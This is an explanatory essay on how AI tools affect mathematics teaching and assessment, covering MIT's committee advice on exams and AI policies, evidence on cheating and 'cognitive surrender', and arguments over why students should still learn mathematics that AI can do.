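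Serrano concluded that many students had cheated. The scores alone wouldn't prove it, because honest students may also do better at home, where they are calmer and may have more time. Serrano and his teaching assistants found a more specific clue when they gave the exam to ChatGPT, which solved one problem by an odd, convoluted method. One student could think of such a method independently, but a whole group is unlikely to think of the same one. Even without cheating, a professor can't learn much about who understands the material best from an exam on which nearly half of the class gets 100.

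The ALEKS records provide much larger-scale evidence for supervision. After the release of ChatGPT, students did worse on word problems in supervised tests and better in unsupervised ones. Summaries differ on the size of the supervised decline. FutureEd equates a fall in correct answers from about 80 percent to about 60 with a 25 percent drop in the odds of a correct answer, but these figures don't match. A fall from 80 to 60 percent would cut the odds from 4 to 1.5, or by more than 60 percent, while a 25 percent drop in the odds would lower a student's chance of answering correctly from 80 percent to 75. The 25 percent drop in the odds fits the study's estimate.

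A supervised exam is therefore the most dependable measure of unassisted performance, but a course can rely on it too much. Many MIT instructors have already given exams more weight or moved writing and coding into class. The committee warns that these changes reduce students' incentive to work on long, difficult problem sets, and that an exam in a single class period gives students little time to think. It also worries that an MIT degree will come to show that graduates are good at exams more than that they can solve hard problems independently.

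If an exam allowed 15 minutes for the proof about six people, for example, most students who had never seen the idea would fail to find it. A sensible examiner would therefore set a more routine question, and students would prepare by practicing routine problems.

The objection about incentives is weaker, because an exam can also be a reason to do the homework. If the professor announces that one exam question will closely resemble a homework problem, students who copied the homework will be at a disadvantage. But students have to realize this in time, and the Turkish students who used the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less. An early, low-stakes exam would show students what they hadn't learned while they could still change how they studied, and it would also be useful practice.

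Longer supervised sessions might let courses keep hard problems. Several MIT instructors asked for rooms where students could complete extended assignments on paper or on computers without AI. A student could spend a whole afternoon there on one proof. The university would have to find the space and pay people to staff it, and many departments already can't afford to staff their laboratory rooms full time.

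For now, the MIT committee prefers supervised, in-person exams to software that locks a student's computer during an exam. The software would be cheaper, but the committee found current versions error-prone and thought they felt like surveillance.

### Asking students to explain a proof

The committee encourages instructors to consider oral exams, portfolios of a semester's work, and homework followed by a conversation in class. An examiner might ask a student who has proved the result about six people whether it also holds for five. It doesn't, because if five people sit in a circle and each knows only the two neighbors, no three all know each other and no three are all strangers. The first step of the proof fails because Maya has only four other people to consider, and she may know two and not know the other two.

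A student who copied the proof could probably recite it but would struggle with that question. A student who had worked through it might not find the circle immediately, but should at least see that a split of two and two causes a problem. Students could prepare by asking a chatbot what an examiner might ask and why each step is necessary, but doing so would itself be a way of studying.

Oral exams don't necessarily take more staff time than written ones, because nobody has to mark a paper afterwards. But a student can discuss only one or two problems in 15 minutes, compared with perhaps eight on a two-hour paper, so luck matters more. Examiners may also differ in how many hints they give, and a nervous student may freeze on a question that would have been easy on paper. Students examined early can also tell their friends what to expect.

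The committee acknowledges that its suggestions would need more teaching assistants and class time, and asks whether to limit class sizes. Its advice is a judgment based on surveys, meetings with students and instructors, and a review of policies elsewhere, rather than on a trial.

A large class could reduce the weekly workload by spreading the conversations over the term. If a professor and assistants spoke to 20 of the 200 students each week for ten minutes each, the conversations would take a little over three hours a week and reach everyone in ten weeks. One conversation is too little to determine a grade, but students who don't know when their turn will come have a reason to understand every assignment.

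### Allowing AI

Michael Brenner of Harvard redesigned his course instead of banning AI from it, the Harvard Gazette (2025) reports. The university had taught the course since before he was born. Brenner rejects the idea that AI is uniquely bad at mathematics, and AI's results in 2026 have proved him right.

A professor who allows AI can set harder problems and doesn't have to guess who used it. Students get practice with tools they expect to need. In a fall 2025 survey at MIT, more than two-thirds of the students who responded thought AI would be important in their careers, but only 25 percent thought the university was preparing them adequately to use it.

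Students may learn to get answers from AI without being able to judge them. An, Baumer and colleagues argue in *Generative AI hasn't changed learning* that AI helps experts but is not similarly helpful to novices trying to become experts. They teach statistics, computer science and related subjects at liberal arts colleges, and they object mainly to students using AI to get answers rather than to refine their understanding. If they are right, allowing AI makes more sense in an advanced course than in first-year calculus, because a doctoral student can tell when a chatbot's proof has skipped a case, while a first-year student may never have written a proof by cases.

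Requiring an explanation is meant to protect novices, but a chatbot can write the explanation as easily as the proof. An explanation reveals much more about what the student understands if the student gives it in person or writes it in class. Explaining also takes time away from solving problems, and in the calculus experiment by Chen, Tang and colleagues, it improved people's later explanations but not their test scores. A professor who wants students to explain mathematics should therefore grade their explanations, or the benefit may not show up in the students' marks.

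### Cognitive surrender

Some of the people who worry most about AI on campus are more concerned about what they call "cognitive surrender" than about cheating. The MIT committee uses the phrase for students who turn to AI at the first hint of struggle. This is narrower than cognitive offloading, because the student gives up on the problem before finding out whether they could have solved it.

Sina Rismanchian, one of the leaders of the ALEKS study, fears that the habit extends well beyond word problems. "This cognitive surrender might be going on in writing, science, everything," he says in AccuTrain's *AI Is Eroding Math Skills with Faster Solutions and Lower Test Scores*. Serrano also worries about students' reliance on AI. "We cannot choose to become idiots," he told the Boston broadcaster GBH in Carapezza's *Cognitive surrender* (2026).

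The ALEKS records can't show that students surrendered in this sense. The researchers saw faster work and weaker supervised scores, but not what else was on students' screens or what they were thinking. Someone who tries the six-person problem for 30 seconds and gives up would leave much the same record as someone who could have solved it but had a deadline in another course. The experiment by Liu, Christian and colleagues is better evidence because some adults who had used AI for fractions skipped more problems after losing it. But the difference was clear only in the first of the two experiments described earlier.

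The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Students told the MIT committee that they were most tempted to let AI do their thinking when they feared missing a deadline, and the committee notes that many of them have a heavy course load and several other activities. Fewer assignments or more flexible deadlines might help these students more than being told to persist. A student who panics whenever a problem looks unfamiliar needs practice at being stuck, preferably with someone nearby who can give a hint.

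That person is often a classmate or a teaching assistant, and the committee thinks AI is keeping students away from both. It reports that attendance at office hours and participation in online discussions fell within three years. Instructors and students also gave anecdotal accounts of a drop in study groups. Barshay reported a similar loss of engagement in the Maryland experiment. The committee says campuses were still recovering from the pandemic, so other changes in student life could have contributed. It proposes that every course include regular work with other people, such as solving problems in groups with a teaching assistant.

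MIT's surveys suggest that many students and staff share these worries, but can't show how many. Only 12 percent of those invited answered the committee's survey, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. The 1,632 respondents broadly agreed that AI made them more productive and that they were becoming more dependent on it, but were divided on whether it helped them learn. Of the 163 people who wrote in a concern of their own, 79 mentioned effects on learning and thinking. In a broader survey of campus life, 23 percent of about 8,200 respondents were optimistic about generative AI.

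### Rules, detectors and grades

Students told the committee that AI rules were confusing and varied from one instructor to the next. The committee recommends that each course choose from four policies and explain its choice. The policies are unrestricted use, use for support only, required use and a complete ban.

The committee expects support-only use to suit many courses, but says it is the hardest rule to write. Such a rule would typically forbid students to paste a whole problem into a chatbot. A student could still describe the six-person problem in their own words and ask where to start. If the chatbot replied "pick one person," it would give away most of the proof, so the professor would have to say whether such hints are allowed. A complete ban is easier to state, but the committee calls enforcing it outside class "essentially impossible."

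Software that claims to detect AI writing won't solve this. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest work would produce about 20 false accusations in a class of 200 honest students with ten assignments each. The committee also warns that detectors may mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text, and that students can use other software to disguise what a chatbot wrote. MIT's disciplinary committee doesn't accept a detector's result alone as sufficient evidence. A document's edit history is more informative. It can show, for instance, that a student produced in four minutes a solution that usually takes three hours.

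MIT students see a double standard when an instructor forbids AI but uses it for slides or grading. The committee recommends that instructors tell students how and why they use AI themselves.

The committee also opposes limits on the number of top grades, arguing that scarcer As would tempt more students to use AI. Higher Ed Dive reports that Harvard plans to cap As for undergraduates from fall 2027 because of grade inflation. The committee's objection is convincing for courses that grade homework, but much less so where grades come from supervised exams, because copying homework wouldn't help a student get an A.

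Neither MIT nor Harvard has settled the wider question of how AI should be used in teaching. *AI and education* (2026), by MIT president Kornbluth, calls the opportunities and risks of AI a "watershed" for MIT and all of higher education. But MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026), a letter sent the same day, passes on the advice about course policies without setting rules for the whole institute. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard AI Debate Heats Up* (2026) reports that Harvard's administration has encouraged AI in teaching while faculty resistance has become more vocal.

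### Homework and AI limits in schools

School teachers have the same problem. Al Rabanera teaches mathematics at La Vista High School in Fullerton, California, to students who are struggling to earn enough credits to graduate. The 74's *The end of homework?* (2026) reports that he has stopped sending home problems that students can paste into a chatbot. Instead, his students might work out interest and monthly payments on a car, make a poster, or invent word problems about their own interests.

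Personal topics offer limited protection because a student can ask a chatbot to invent a word problem about basketball. Rabanera's design challenges should work better because students do them in class, where he can see who is stuck. Interesting topics may still help by making students less inclined to want a shortcut.

Denise Pope, whose team surveys high school students about cheating, thinks the alarm about AI and homework is somewhat overdone. In a study of nearly 30,000 students, 32.7 percent said they had copied someone else's homework in the past month, and 32.8 percent reported using AI without permission, according to LA School Report. Pope says students are replacing one shortcut with another. Because students also copy from each other, homework was never a very reliable measure of what they know. But copying requires at least one student to do the work, while a whole class can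 use a chatbot without anyone solving the problem.

New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced limits on AI in classrooms in September 2026. The educator behind Math Misery? objects that such bans won't stop students from using AI at home, and predicts that any policy will create "a black market of sorts." He is right about homework, but a classroom limit can still protect the practice that students do at school. Most school classes also meet often enough for teachers to move more practice into lessons. A university course with three lectures a week has much less class time for this.

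## Arguments over why students should learn mathematics that AI can do

Professors who stop grading homework or move exams into a supervised room assume that students should still be able to do mathematics without AI. Some students are no longer sure of this. *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (Ranade, 2026) quotes a student who used to be motivated but doesn't feel like making an effort "now that all the models can do everything with just a prompt."

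Mathematicians have given students several reasons to keep learning mathematics that AI can do. Some are reasons for everyone to learn a little mathematics, while others only show that the world needs some experts.

### Does mathematics teach people to think?

Po-Shen Loh, a Carnegie Mellon University mathematician and former coach of the U.S. team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, says mathematics teaches people how to think and was never mainly about memorizing formulas. Carnegie Mellon University's *A New Equation* (2026) summarizes his view that mathematics is one of the few "sandboxes" where students can safely invent and test their own ideas. For example, a student might guess that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n and can test the guess without risk. It holds for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where the result is 41 × 41.

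Evan Tsingos, a Harvard student of physics and mathematics, makes a similar argument in *Math Is Still Worth Studying in the Age of AI* (2026). Tsingos says that students can't hide gaps in their reasoning when they write a proof, because every step needs a justification, and that this way of thinking is useful in all parts of life.

The claim that learning mathematics helps students reason about unrelated problems is a very ambitious claim about transfer, and psychologists have doubted it for a century. For *Mental Discipline in High School Studies* (1924), Edward Thorndike tested more than 8,000 American high school students at the beginning and end of a school year. The subjects they took made little difference to how much their general reasoning improved. The most able students improved the most, whatever they studied. Thorndike thought subjects such as geometry had seemed to train the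 mind because able students took them.

A more recent study, *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (2013), found results more favorable to mathematics. Nina Attridge and Matthew Inglis followed English sixth-formers for a year, some taking mathematics and others English literature, and tested them on abstract "if … then" statements. For example, if every card with a D has the number 3, it doesn't follow that a card with a 3 has a D, though many people think it does. The mathematics students' reasoning changed more than the literature students' did, although nobody had taught them this kind of logic.

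The change was only partly an improvement. The mathematics students moved toward treating the statement as irrelevant to any card without a D. Someone who reads it that way will avoid the mistake above, but may also reject the valid conclusion that a card without a 3 can't have a D. The students had also chosen their own subjects, so those who chose mathematics may have been likely to change in this way anyway.

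Studying mathematics therefore probably changes how people reason about abstract statements. There is much less reason to believe it helps them judge a politician's argument or a medical claim, and other subjects may do that better. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Undergraduate Training on Reasoning* (1990), Darrin Lehman and Richard Nisbett tracked American undergraduates and found that students of psychology and other social sciences improved far more at statistical reasoning about everyday problems than natural science or humanities students did.

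Loh's sandbox is easier to defend if the claim is only that students learn to test mathematical ideas by testing some. That claim also explains what a student loses by copying a proof from a chatbot, which is practice in testing their own ideas. Loh doesn't defend every kind of mathematical training. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in November that too many people waste their time trying to show that they are a better "machine."

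### Keeping the understanding

In *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI’s Role in Research and Teaching*, by the student reporters Tang and Zhao (2026), the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says people should use AI to increase human understanding and not let knowledge "only be stored in machines." Tsingos agrees, arguing that people who want to understand the world need mathematics even if AI becomes far better at it than they are. He doesn't want humanity to give up an understanding that took centuries to build.

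The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives this worry some support, because computers confirmed it before mathematicians had absorbed its ideas. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede even argue that a real proof has to give people insight. Many mathematicians wanted that insight and don't yet have it, though this definition of proof is no reason to doubt the result.

Ahsan Khan, a research associate at Harvard, told Tang and Zhao that a result's accuracy matters more than its source. He said the equations of general relativity would be the same whether Einstein, Hilbert or ChatGPT had found them. That is true, but a physicist still has to understand the equations to know what they predict about a black hole. Khan's point about who finds a result is compatible with Wood's about who understands it afterward.

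Tarik Aougab of Haverford College describes a more radical view, in which a society that cares only about truth should fund whatever produces the most of it, whether a person or a computer model. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) answers that mathematics is by definition a human practice. That definition won't persuade anyone who only wants the theorems and doesn't care whether they count as mathematics.

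A bigger difficulty for Wood and Tsingos is that humanity can understand something without every person understanding it. Most people who cross a bridge couldn't calculate the load on it. A few hundred thousand well-trained mathematicians, scientists and engineers might be enough to preserve the knowledge. If so, it is hard to see why a 15-year-old who wants to be a nurse must learn to factor quadratics. The best reply is that nobody can pick out the future experts at age 11, so schools have to teach many children enough mathematics for some of them to discover that they want more. This supports teaching mathematics widely at first, but the argument weakens with each further year of compulsory algebra.

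### The search for knowledge

Tes' *If AI solved one of maths' hardest problems, why study maths?* (2026) presents professor Dan Abramson's view that mathematics remains an alluring, human quest for knowledge after the Riemann hypothesis.

In *A Second-Rate Mind's Apology*, for example, the pseudonymous amateur shoubidouwah (2026) describes opening a book on topology and functional analysis on the day of the Riemann announcement, with pleasure, because it had been out of reach a few weeks before. shoubidouwah argues that people will go on discovering things but will never be the first to discover them.

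School students have always worked out mathematics that other people already knew, and AI has not changed that. A child who works out why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is rediscovering a result known for more than two thousand years. People have also kept playing chess since computers became better at it than they are.

But people who like chess choose to play it. If mathematics is worth learning for the joy of the search, schools have a reason to offer it, as they offer music, but much less reason to require it of children who don't enjoy it. Tsingos himself distrusts appeals to the beauty of mathematics because they depend on taste, and he finds much of the subject "decidedly not beautiful." Few classrooms feel much like a search, either. In a talk summarized in the National Academies' *Mathematics Education in the Age of AI* (2026), the mathematics educator Junaid Mubeen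 blamed students' use of AI partly on problems that don't arouse their curiosity and on grading that emphasizes correct answers. His complaint doesn't refute Abramson's argument, but a teacher who relies on that argument needs to choose interesting problems.

### Judging what AI produces

The most practical argument is that people who use AI need enough mathematics to judge its answers. According to Math Misery?, getting answers is a proper life skill, but people also have to ask whether an answer passes the "sniff test." *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that students must still decide what to ask.

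Suppose a farmer has 40 meters of fencing and wants the largest possible rectangular pen against the side of a barn. The farmer asks an AI which rectangle with a perimeter of 40 meters has the largest area. The AI correctly proves that it is a square with sides of 10 meters and an area of 100 square meters.

But the farmer asked the wrong question. The barn forms one side of the pen, so the fence has to cover only three. If the two sides that meet the barn are x meters long, the third is 40 − 2x, and the area is x(40 − 2x). This is largest when x is 10, which makes the third side 20 meters and the area 200 square meters. The AI answered the farmer's question correctly, but its pen would have had half that area.

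Checking the proof wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the question. The farmer could catch it by imagining the 10-meter square against the barn and noticing that it uses only 30 meters of fence. That takes some addition and a clear idea of what a perimeter is, but not calculus or even the algebra above. So the example supports teaching people to connect mathematics to a situation, but gives little support to teaching everyone to find the maximum by hand.

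Other mistakes do take technical knowledge to notice. Math Misery? mentions sin(3.1π), which a calculator will get wrong if it is set to degrees instead of radians. The correct answer is about −0.309, but the calculator will give about 0.169. Both are plausible values for a sine. A user who knows that the sine turns negative just past 3π will see that 0.169 has the wrong sign, but anyone else will probably copy it down.

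One objection is that AI can catch these mistakes too. A good model might ask the farmer whether the pen stands alone, and would solve the right problem if the farmer mentioned the barn. As models get better at asking, users will need to catch fewer mistakes themselves. They will still have to know what they want and recognize which facts matter, but for most everyday purposes that takes only a modest amount of mathematics.

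Professionals need far more mathematics. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, argues that no species has ever handed control to a less capable one, so people must keep steering AI, with an expert in charge wherever it controls something important, from banking to drinking water. He expects this to create more skilled jobs than there are people to fill them. That prediction depends on companies and governments paying for the experts, and they may prefer to let the AI run unsupervised. Loh also acknowledges relying on the axiom that humans should help humanity flourish. Even if he is right, his argument mainly supports training experts, and an expert in drinking water needs different mathematics from an expert in banking.

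### Which techniques can students stop learning?

If people need mathematics mainly to frame problems and judge answers, schools could stop teaching some techniques for finding answers, as they have done before. Hughes Hallett (2025), in *How Will Mathematics Be Learned in the Age of AI?*, recalls that people once had to work out 125 ÷ 38.27 without a machine. She calls such calculation drudgery and says it led to "sanitized" applications. Textbook authors who know that students will divide by hand choose numbers that divide neatly, unlike most real measurements.

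Conrad Wolfram wants to go much further, with a syllabus that integrates computation and AI, according to Tes' *Why maths curricula must evolve for the ‘computational age’* (2024). He has a commercial interest because he runs a company that sells software for computation, but mathematicians without such an interest have raised the same possibility. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that fluency may come to mean understanding which tasks to perform and why, and proposes that universities put more emphasis on posing problems, communicating ideas and criticizing arguments.

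The strongest argument for dropping techniques is that lesson time is limited. Three weeks of practice at difficult integrals could be spent on statistics instead, which would probably be more useful to most students.

*The meaning of doing mathematics* (2025) argues against this, comparing skipping the hard parts and curating AI's output to running a marathon without the shorter training sessions. It notes that first graders still learn multiplication tables even though many devices can multiply. But the comparison assumes that each technique is useful training, which is the point in dispute. Most schools have stopped teaching students to extract square roots by hand, and few mathematicians want them to start again.

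Aougab's own experience supports both sides. He writes in *Navigating the AI crisis* that he can't remember ever needing the exact solution of an ordinary differential equation in his research, though he admits that practicing such solutions helped him develop as a mathematician. These equations describe how a quantity changes. A simple example is dy/dt = 2y, which describes a population growing at a rate proportional to its size. Its solution is y = Ce²ᵗ, where C is the starting population. A student who works this out learns why such populations grow exponentially. But by the twentieth equation, each solved with a different trick, the student may be learning little besides the tricks.

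A sensible course might therefore have students solve the first few equations by hand and leave most of the rest to software. Students also need repetition to remember a method, so it is hard to say how many they should solve themselves. A department could find out by letting some randomly chosen classes skip half of the exercises and comparing how all the students do in the next course. That would be more informative than asking professors, who all learned the old way and succeeded.

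### What happened with calculators

Teachers had a similar argument about pocket calculators. The two reviews of classroom studies mentioned earlier were favorable overall, with some qualifications. In *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (1986), Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart found that average students who used calculators alongside traditional teaching improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to hinder average students' basic skills, perhaps because children that age were still learning the arithmetic that the calculator did for them.

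In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators* (2003), Aimee Ellington found that students' skills improved when they had calculators in both lessons and tests. When they took the tests without calculators, the results were mixed, though she found no harm. People who cite calculators as proof that a tool can do students' work and leave them more skilled are therefore claiming somewhat more than she found.

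Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks the comparison is dangerous anyway. Jackson (2025), in *LLMs are not calculators*, argues that calculators took over a narrow skill, arithmetic with big numbers, which people could lack and still function perfectly well. Estimating was always a separate ability, and calculators left it alone. AI can summarize and write for its users, and if writing is a way of thinking, people who stop writing may think less well. Jackson's conclusion warns that AI has entered the reading, writing and reasoning through which students learn. (A footnote says that ChatGPT drafted this conclusion and that it was better than the one Jackson had written.)

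Jackson considered language models poor at exact reasoning when he wrote. The proofs of 2026 have made that judgment out of date, but they strengthen his main argument, because AI can now take over exact reasoning too. He acknowledges that calculators may have done unnoticed damage, and that AI could help students who have good ideas but trouble expressing them, such as those with dyslexia.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, sees more continuity between AI and earlier tools. He told The World, in *AI is rapidly changing math, and mathematicians are defining their role*, that every new tool adds to what people can do and makes some older techniques less relevant. "I think that's okay," he said.

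Litt is right about mathematicians, who already have the older skills and can decide which to let go, but students are still learning them. In the calculator studies, teachers usually kept teaching arithmetic, whereas the Turkish students who did worse after using a plain chatbot could have it do all their practice for them. On present evidence, the calculator is a fair comparison for a tool that does one step of a problem whose method the student already knows, but a poor one for a chatbot that does the whole problem.

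### The debate at Harvard

Tang and Zhao interviewed a dozen Harvard mathematicians, researchers and lecturers, who disagree more sharply about research than about teaching. Khan cares whether a result is accurate, while Wood wants people to understand it. Tomer Schlank uses AI to search the literature and write code, but has "serious concerns" about AI companies' profit motives. Michał Szachniewicz uses it to tidy his lecture notes, but would rather discuss a problem with a colleague than with ChatGPT.

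Several introductory courses stopped using technology in class this fall. Brendan Kelly, who directs the introductory program, hopes to balance AI tools with meaningful learning. In September, 24 mathematicians met at a summit that the mathematics department co-hosted. They recommended training students to use AI in research and giving more written and oral assessments in person.

Those recommendations are compatible if the first applies mainly to beginners and the second to students who can already write a proof. The remaining dispute is over when a student should move from the first group to the second. Michael Brenner, who redesigned his Harvard course around AI, would presumably set that point earlier than the teachers of the tech-free courses. Khan was talking about research, so his view doesn't necessarily favor setting it even earlier. A person can think that the origin of a theorem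 doesn't matter and still want first-year students to prove some themselves.

### Careers and learning

Many students who ask why they should learn mathematics want to know whether it will get them a job. One undergraduate wrote to Álvaro Lozano-Robledo to ask whether academic mathematics would have room for anyone but the brightest, and whether AI would surpass people at research within five to ten years. In *What should we tell our students?*, Lozano-Robledo (2026) advises such students to stay calm and keep studying. He admits that nobody knows the answers, and that it is easier for a tenured professor to be hopeful. He worries most that mathematics will lose a whole generation.

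*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) provides the best evidence on how young mathematicians see their prospects. The three MIT researchers surveyed 268 people at nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8. About 85 percent were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Of the 266 who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9 percent said their chance of staying had fallen over the previous couple of months.

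That number doesn't measure how far the chances fell, since someone who went from 90 percent to 85 counts the same as someone who went from 90 to 10. The survey also spread through department mailing lists, word of mouth and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. Almost everyone answered before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 further results, which are unlikely to have made respondents more optimistic.

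Much of what respondents wrote was about money and hiring. One feared that a university would spend $2,000 on AI use instead of $40,000 on a postdoc. Another asked how a hiring committee would recognize talent if AI could reproduce a candidate's papers. These are serious problems for the people concerned, but they don't affect whether a 14-year-old should learn algebra, since very few 14-year-olds would become professors even without AI. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* similarly distinguishes the threat to mathematicians' careers from the threat to what mathematics does for the world, either of which AI could damage without damaging the other.

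Other respondents disagreed about how AI had affected their own learning. One could understand papers much faster, because AI answered questions that would otherwise have waited for a meeting with an adviser. Another had started asking AI to explain arguments step by step and found it harder each time to work through one alone: "I genuinely feel this is making me stupider." A third got stuck less often, but had missed some obvious observations because they weren't among the AI's suggestions. These respondents have years of training, so if some of them feel their skills slipping, beginners have at least as much reason to be careful. But the respondents may have misjudged AI's effect on them, as the Turkish students misjudged how much they had learned.

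The small problems that supervisors give new researchers can help them both learn and build careers. One respondent's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older graduate student needed and that AI could probably do now. The respondent learned a great deal from it, gained a mentor for the rest of the PhD, and wants supervisors to keep giving students such problems, even when ChatGPT could solve them.
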